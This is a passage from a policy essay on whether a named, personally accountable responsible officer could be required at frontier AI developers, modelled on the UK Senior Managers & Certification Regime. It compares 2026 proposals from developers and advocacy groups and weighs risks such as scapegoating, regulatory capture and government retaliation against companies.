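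The references that banks must collect have also caused difficulty. They are meant to stop people with bad records from moving quietly between firms. In the PRA's survey, 85% of firms said the references they received were mostly or always good enough. But Hickman and Brener's interviewees, particularly the lawyers, worried that employers who feared being sued were writing vague references, which could conceal misconduct.

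### Clearer responsibilities and fewer failures

The FCA and PRA received 140 responses to their 2023 discussion paper. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) gives the share of respondents who agreed with four statements. Some respondents scored the statements themselves, and officials inferred the views of others from their written answers.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
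|---|---|---|
| The regime has made it easier to hold individuals to account | 89% | 2% |
| Its fitness tests help firms appoint qualified senior managers | 78% | 5% |
| It has improved safety, soundness and conduct within firms | 71% | 8% |
| It has made it easier for firms to discipline staff | 57% | 12% |

Support was strongest for the statement about accountability and weaker for those about conduct and discipline. The same respondents, who had an interest in the outcome, answered every question, so a general wish to please the regulators cannot explain the difference. Other evidence also supports the claim about accountability, since the PRA's supervisors increasingly ask for a named manager and the Australian interviews produced a similar result. The claim that firms have become safer depends mostly on opinion, and the extra capital banks now hold could explain much of any improvement.

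TSB's computer migration failed two years after the regime began. The regime helped the PRA establish who had vouched for the supplier, but it did not prevent the disruption. This one case doesn't show that the regime never prevents failures, because researchers cannot observe a failure that a manager avoided by postponing a dangerous project.

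## How could such a regime be written for frontier AI, and what speaks against it?

Lawmakers could make a frontier AI leader personally answerable in five main ways, from the lightest, making the company publish the name of its responsible officer, to the heaviest, requiring a regulator's approval before the officer starts work. Only approval depends on something like a licence, which no law in the US, the UK or the EU requires AI developers to hold. Most proposals from developers and campaigners place every duty on the company. Two ask for a named officer, but neither gives that officer a duty to the state. The objection with the best recent evidence is that a government could use its power over appointments to punish a company it dislikes. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and courts have disagreed about whether such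 labels were lawful.

### Five options, from a published name to prior approval

A law could require each developer to name in its safety framework the officer accountable for carrying it out. California could do this by adding one item to the ten subjects that SB 53 already requires a framework to cover, and its attorney general could enforce it along with the others. Outsiders would no longer have to guess who was in charge, as they did after OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team. But the company could replace the named officer whenever it liked, and the officer would take on no duty by being named.

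If AI developers had to register their responsible officers with an authority, officials would notice when a post stood empty for months or had three holders in a year. Under Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which replaced the Banking Executive Accountability Regime in March 2024, banks must register their accountable executives with the regulators and confirm that they are suitable. The regulators do not vet the executives first but can disqualify them later. To stay current, an AI register would need an authority to keep it, a short deadline for reporting changes and a penalty for missing that deadline.

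The EU has a stronger version for very large online platforms, which do not need a licence. Under the Digital Services Act, each platform must appoint an independent head of compliance, give that person's name to the European Commission, and get its management body's approval before removing them. A similar rule would close a gap in Anthropic's policy, which does not settle who can dismiss the RSO.

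An annual certification requires someone to vouch for the company in writing. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify personally that, as far as they know, each financial report contains no important falsehood, and that they have assessed the company's controls. Someone who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

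New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms offer a better model for AI in one respect. The two executives who sign a firm's filing each April can either certify that the firm materially complied or acknowledge that it did not and give a timetable for fixing the problems. An RSO who doubted the firm's compliance would need that second option, because otherwise they could only certify it anyway or refuse to sign.

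Certification works best against people who lie, and prosecutors have to prove that they lied. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy argued that they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An AI officer could also truthfully certify that the company had followed a very weak framework.

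A statutory duty to take reasonable steps covers carelessness as well as dishonesty. It would give the officer a standard of conduct, which Anthropic's policy lacks, and would let somebody outside the company decide the consequences of a failure. Legislators would have to specify which rules the company must obey, who answers for each area, who investigates, and which court or tribunal hears a challenge.

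This duty does not require regulators to approve anyone. Australian bank executives must take reasonable steps to protect the soundness of their bank, though they take up their posts without prior approval. The law does not fine them for failing in this duty alone, but they can lose deferred pay and be disqualified. In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require an internet company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. If the company fails to answer properly, that manager commits a crime unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The British duty is narrow, but it applies to executives at technology companies that need no licence to operate.

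Prior approval goes furthest, because the company would no longer choose its officer alone. A regulator could object to a candidate who also ran the research department or had misled another authority.

| Option | Flaw of a self-created post that it addresses | What the law must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Published name | Outsiders cannot tell who is in charge | One more required item in the safety framework |
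| Registered name | The company can replace the officer or leave the post empty unnoticed | An authority to keep the register and a deadline for reporting changes |
| Signed certification | Nobody personally vouches to outsiders that the company kept its rules | A required signatory and a penalty for false statements |
| Duty to take reasonable steps | The company sets the standard and decides the consequences | Binding rules, investigators and a court or tribunal |
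| Prior approval | The company alone chooses the officer | Criteria, assessors, appeals and something the regulator can withhold |

Lawmakers can combine these options and do not have to start with the first one in the table. None of them gives the officer the power to stop a release, so a statute would have to add it, for example by forbidding a developer to deploy a model without the officer's written approval.

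### Why approval depends on a licence

In Britain it is a crime to carry on a regulated financial activity, such as taking deposits, without permission from the regulators. The approval rules for managers apply to firms that hold this permission. If a bank insisted on appointing someone the PRA had refused, the PRA could restrict its business or ultimately withdraw its permission to operate. Licensing also provides what regulators need to run the approval system, including a list of the firms covered, their fees and regular information about them.

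An AI developer needs no such permission. Any company with enough money and computer chips can train a frontier model, so a regulator that rejected the company's responsible officer would have no licence it could revoke.

Statutes and proposals already use thresholds to decide whom rules cover, which can be done without a licence. Anthropic suggests covering developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only five to ten American companies that produce frontier systems. Congress could forbid any company above a threshold to appoint a responsible officer without approval.

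A company might leave the officer's post empty or fill it without approval, since a fine might cost less than a delayed release. A power to block models could take the place of a licence. Anthropic's June 2026 framework lists, among possible remedies, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects specified violations. If lawmakers counted an empty or unapproved officer's post as a violation, the regulator would have a strong sanction. But a later Anthropic draft would let the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), and a dispute over an appointment would not meet that test.

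Governments could also use their purchasing as a sanction. OpenAI proposes that federal agencies should not use frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and a government could likewise refuse to buy from a developer without an approved officer. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the government fully controls its purchasing and would need no new authority to use it. This power is also dangerous because it is so easy to use, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

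The US government has already held back models without a licensing law. It intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) writes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". Developers therefore face some of the burden of a licence without the published rules and rights of appeal that normally come with one.

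### Which authority could act

**United States.** No federal agency has clear authority over the people who run AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models that developers share with it voluntarily. It has also been unstable, and its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

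New York's new oversight office is in a better position to start. From January 2027 it will collect disclosure statements from large developers. It might be able to require those statements to name an officer, but giving that officer a personal duty would need new legislation. Federal law could also remove the state's role. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, and Khan warns that Congress could do this years before the federal evaluation methods meant to replace those laws are ready. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposals, and ARI favors letting states set stricter rules.

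Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive legislation, which may help. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes one professor of public policy who expects them to regulate more actively and another who expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass. A first attempt may therefore still be most likely in the states.

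**European Union.** The AI Office is the natural authority. Developers already have to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model crosses the computing threshold for systemic risk, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Officials could revise the Code of Practice to ask developers to name a responsible officer, but this would bind only the code's signatories. A personal duty or an approval requirement would need an amendment to the AI Act. The European Central Bank already vets board members at the largest euro-area banks, but that too depends on banks needing a licence.

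In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and cannot compel anyone to cooperate. The FCA and PRA have experience running a regime for senior managers, but their powers stop at regulated finance. Ofcom has powers over technology companies but no remit over the training of frontier models. Parliament would have to extend the remit of one of these bodies or create a new one.

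### What the 2026 proposals would require of individuals

Of the developers' proposals, Anthropic's June framework comes closest to naming a responsible person by law. Every covered developer would publish a safety framework identifying "the corporate officer primarily accountable" for carrying it out. The company, not the officer, would certify compliance each year and pay civil penalties for material misrepresentation. The officer's name would be public, but being named would carry no legal consequence.

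Dario Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, is tougher on companies. He wants risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, mandatory testing by the government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside every frontier company. He would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances. The government could block training as well as releases. Stanton's summary of the five principles includes no duty for any individual, and it omits even the named officer from Anthropic's own June document. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and his remedy is to supervise the companies more closely.

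OpenAI published its blueprint, also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June. The company wants Congress to build a national framework from the three state laws, with yearly independent audits covering developers' internal controls and governance structures. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under the blueprint, companies "should face enforceable consequences" for breaking their obligations, but they are not asked to name an accountable person. Khan judged the section on consequences the least developed part of the plan, although the other duties depend on it.

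In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release, and testing could later become compulsory. Kahn's account of the plan includes standards for publishing information, cybersecurity and research funding, but nothing about executives.

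Licensing individuals is one of FINRA's main tools. It licenses securities professionals, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes, and can bar them from the industry. FINRA also requires each brokerage's chief executive to certify every year that the firm has processes for complying with the rules. If the United States copied FINRA faithfully, AI developers would have registered individuals and a signed certificate from the start. The Trump administration was considering a body of this kind in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

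Amodei's preferred model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also regulates people. The FAA requires airlines to fill posts such as director of safety and chief pilot with qualified people, and to report any departure from these posts within ten days. Neither Anthropic's framework nor the published summary of Amodei's principles includes similar requirements. OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed an international forum, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, that would certify countries and companies.

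ARI's blueprint goes further than Anthropic's. Each developer would have to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework, then file the framework with a federal regulator, which would publish all the frameworks in a catalogue. A government team would supervise each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest American banks. ARI says the naming rule would provide "direct accountability", but it puts the penalties for failing to deal with frontier risks on the developer. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

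The Future of Life Institute published a model bill in July that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. According to the bill's two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), these catastrophes include any event that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500 or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. Under strict liability, victims would not have to argue about who decided what inside the company, but the case might then never identify who made the decisions. The summary puts responsibility on "the companies behind" a model and gives executives no duty.

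Britain has made even less progress. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that any narrow AI safety bill should aim to build regulators' capacity and improve scientific understanding of the risks to the public, neither of which requires a developer to name a responsible officer.

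| Proposal | Must the company name an officer? | Would that person owe a legal duty? | Main pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, in its published framework | No | Fines and, as an option, a ban on new models |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Not among the five principles | No | Government power to block training and releases |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | No | No | Evaluation before release, without a power to block |
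| Hassabis, July 2026 | No | No | Voluntary testing that could become compulsory |
| ARI | Yes, in a framework filed with a regulator | No | Penalties, standing supervision and emergency orders |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | No | No | Liability without proof of fault after a catastrophe |

Chief executives have an obvious reason not to propose penalties for chief executives. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ARI and the Future of Life Institute do not run AI companies and do not propose such penalties either. Political caution probably matters too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators dropped parts of New York's RAISE Act, including what would have been a new requirement to designate senior personnel.

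### Blame could fall on a junior employee

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, US prosecutors charged only one person, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. An AI company could set up a scapegoat in advance by giving the title of responsible officer to a middle manager with no control over releases.

The law can prevent this by defining the post according to its power. American aviation rules require an airline to identify an "accountable executive", who must have final authority over its operations and control the money and staff those operations need. Under a similar rule, an AI company could not choose a policy manager. Anthropic's RSO might not qualify either, because the company's policy lets the RSO oversee resources but does not give the post a budget. A separate duty on the chief executive would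 also help, so that naming an officer did not remove the chief executive's own responsibility.

The lightest option, publishing the responsible officer's name, carries the greatest risk of scapegoating. It gives the public somebody to blame but gives the officer no new power and no standard by which to defend their conduct. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, an officer could show that they had asked for more security engineers and that the chief executive had refused. Lawmakers who require only a published name in order to spare the officer may therefore leave them worse off.

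### Able people might refuse the job

The job requires someone who understands frontier models and can say no to a chief executive, and few people can do both. The risk of personal liability could deter some of them, as cases in computer security suggest. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of hiding a data breach from federal investigators. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the security chief of the software company SolarWinds over what the company had told investors about its defences, then dropped the case in 2025. Many security chiefs feared being held personally responsible for attacks they could not have stopped.

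Sullivan was convicted of concealment, though, not of failing to keep hackers out. A law can make that distinction clear. ARI would protect developers that find and correct their own filing errors in good faith, and would never penalise a developer solely for a truthful disclosure. Lawmakers could give the responsible officer the same protection.

Most British banks reported no trouble filling their senior posts after the Senior Managers Regime began, but a similar regime could have a larger effect on recruitment at AI companies. A banker who dislikes personal liability has few equivalent jobs outside regulated finance, while an AI scientist can turn down the officer's post and keep a highly paid research job at the same company. But the law could give the officer the right to see all the evidence, the right to refuse a release and protection from quiet dismissal, which would make the post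 more attractive to people who want to do it properly. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger, so starting with one or two posts at each developer would make sense.

### No single person decides how a model turns out

Hundreds of people influence a frontier model through its data, training methods, tests and safeguards, so it would be unfair to treat one person as having made all their choices. The British regime deals with the same problem in banks by making a manager answer for how an area is run, not for each decision made there.

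This works well for a release, which happens on a particular day after somebody agrees to it. It works less well for the automation of AI research, which happens gradually and without a single decision. Each team gives its AI tools a little more to do, and after a year people may be checking very little of the work. An owner could not manage this change without measuring it, and Khan notes that the field has no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

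ARI proposes partial measures that an officer could sign for. Developers would report every quarter how much of their computing power went to autonomous AI work and what share of the results a person had examined, and would report any material change within four business days. If the share of AI-written work that people checked fell from 50% to 5% in three months, the officer might not have made any of the decisions that caused the fall, but would have to know about it and explain the company's response. Anthropic's RSO and chief executive already have to judge how far automation has gone, so these reports would make that judgment more precise.

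### The regulator might be weak or captured

FINRA's record gives reasons for caution about industry-funded supervision. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

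Capture could also happen through staff and standards. A regulator would have to hire people from frontier companies, because few others have the necessary experience. Khan therefore thinks conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods between jobs are essential, and she criticises OpenAI for leaving them out. She also worries that developers would help write the tests, because a neutral law built on the industry's benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime". Larger companies might also welcome complicated rules because, unlike start-ups, they already employ the lawyers and security teams needed to follow them.

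To address some of these weaknesses, ARI would route private inspectors' fees through a fund that the regulator controls, rotate the inspectors and restrict movement between them and the developers. It would not let them decide whether a developer's safety framework was good enough. Money is a harder problem. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects the agency to struggle to match what its specialists could earn in industry.

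Personal accountability is less exposed to this problem than model testing. An official needs rare skills to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, but far less expertise to establish that an officer signed a certificate while holding an internal report that contradicted it. A modest agency could run a register and prosecute false certificates while it built up the expertise to assess candidates or question difficult judgements. But a captured agency might decline to bring even the easy cases, which is a reason to let a state attorney general or another prosecutor bring them too.

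### A government could gain a hold over company leaders

The test for approving a banker includes honesty, integrity and reputation, and a hostile official could interpret all three loosely. Under a similar test for AI, an administration that disliked a company's politics might refuse its chosen officer or delay the decision. This would be easier than a public fight with the company, and harder to detect because a candidate may withdraw without receiving a formal refusal.

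The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that the worry is realistic. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allowed the department to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the government had used two different laws.

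In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the majority's view that the Pentagon had "ample support" for the label. The two judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

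On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its September ruling. In its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

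Neither case was about an individual, and the Pentagon has a legitimate interest in whether its suppliers are reliable. A purchaser may also decline to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. But the California court found that the government had gone further and punished the company for what it said. If the same government had been able to approve or refuse Anthropic's RSO, it would have had another way to put pressure on the company. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Officials who disqualify someone for a past job at one company might well do the same to a candidate for a private post.

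Defenders of regulation can reply that the government already has this kind of power over AI companies. It has delayed models under improvised rules and labelled a supplier a security risk without a senior managers regime. A statute that listed the grounds for refusing a candidate, required written reasons and gave the candidate a quick appeal could leave officials with less freedom than they have now. Amodei asks for a similarly defined process for models, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

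Anthropic's June framework contains other safeguards against agency overreach. The agency could act only on listed violations, would have to treat equivalent models alike, and might have to go to court for every remedy. If these rules were applied to officers, a regulator could not consider a company's public statements, political donations or refusals to sign contracts. An officer could also stay in post while a court heard the case, unless the government had shown evidence of dishonesty.

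These protections depend on judges willing to question the government, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that judges may defer when officials cite national security. A law on AI officers should therefore keep the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies out of decisions about individuals and ensure that nobody is refused on secret grounds. Even then, the regulator's leaders might owe their jobs to the president.

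The lighter options give a government less power to abuse. An authority that only keeps a register cannot veto an appointment. Enforcing a duty in court requires presenting evidence in public, although an ambitious state attorney general could still choose targets for political reasons. In the United States, where litigation over the Pentagon's powers continues, a register, a signed certificate and a duty enforced in court would be a safer start than prior approval. However, an unsuitable officer could then take up the post and sign off a dangerous model before anybody had the power to object. Prior approval would carry less risk in Britain, where a specialist tribunal has already overruled the financial regulators.
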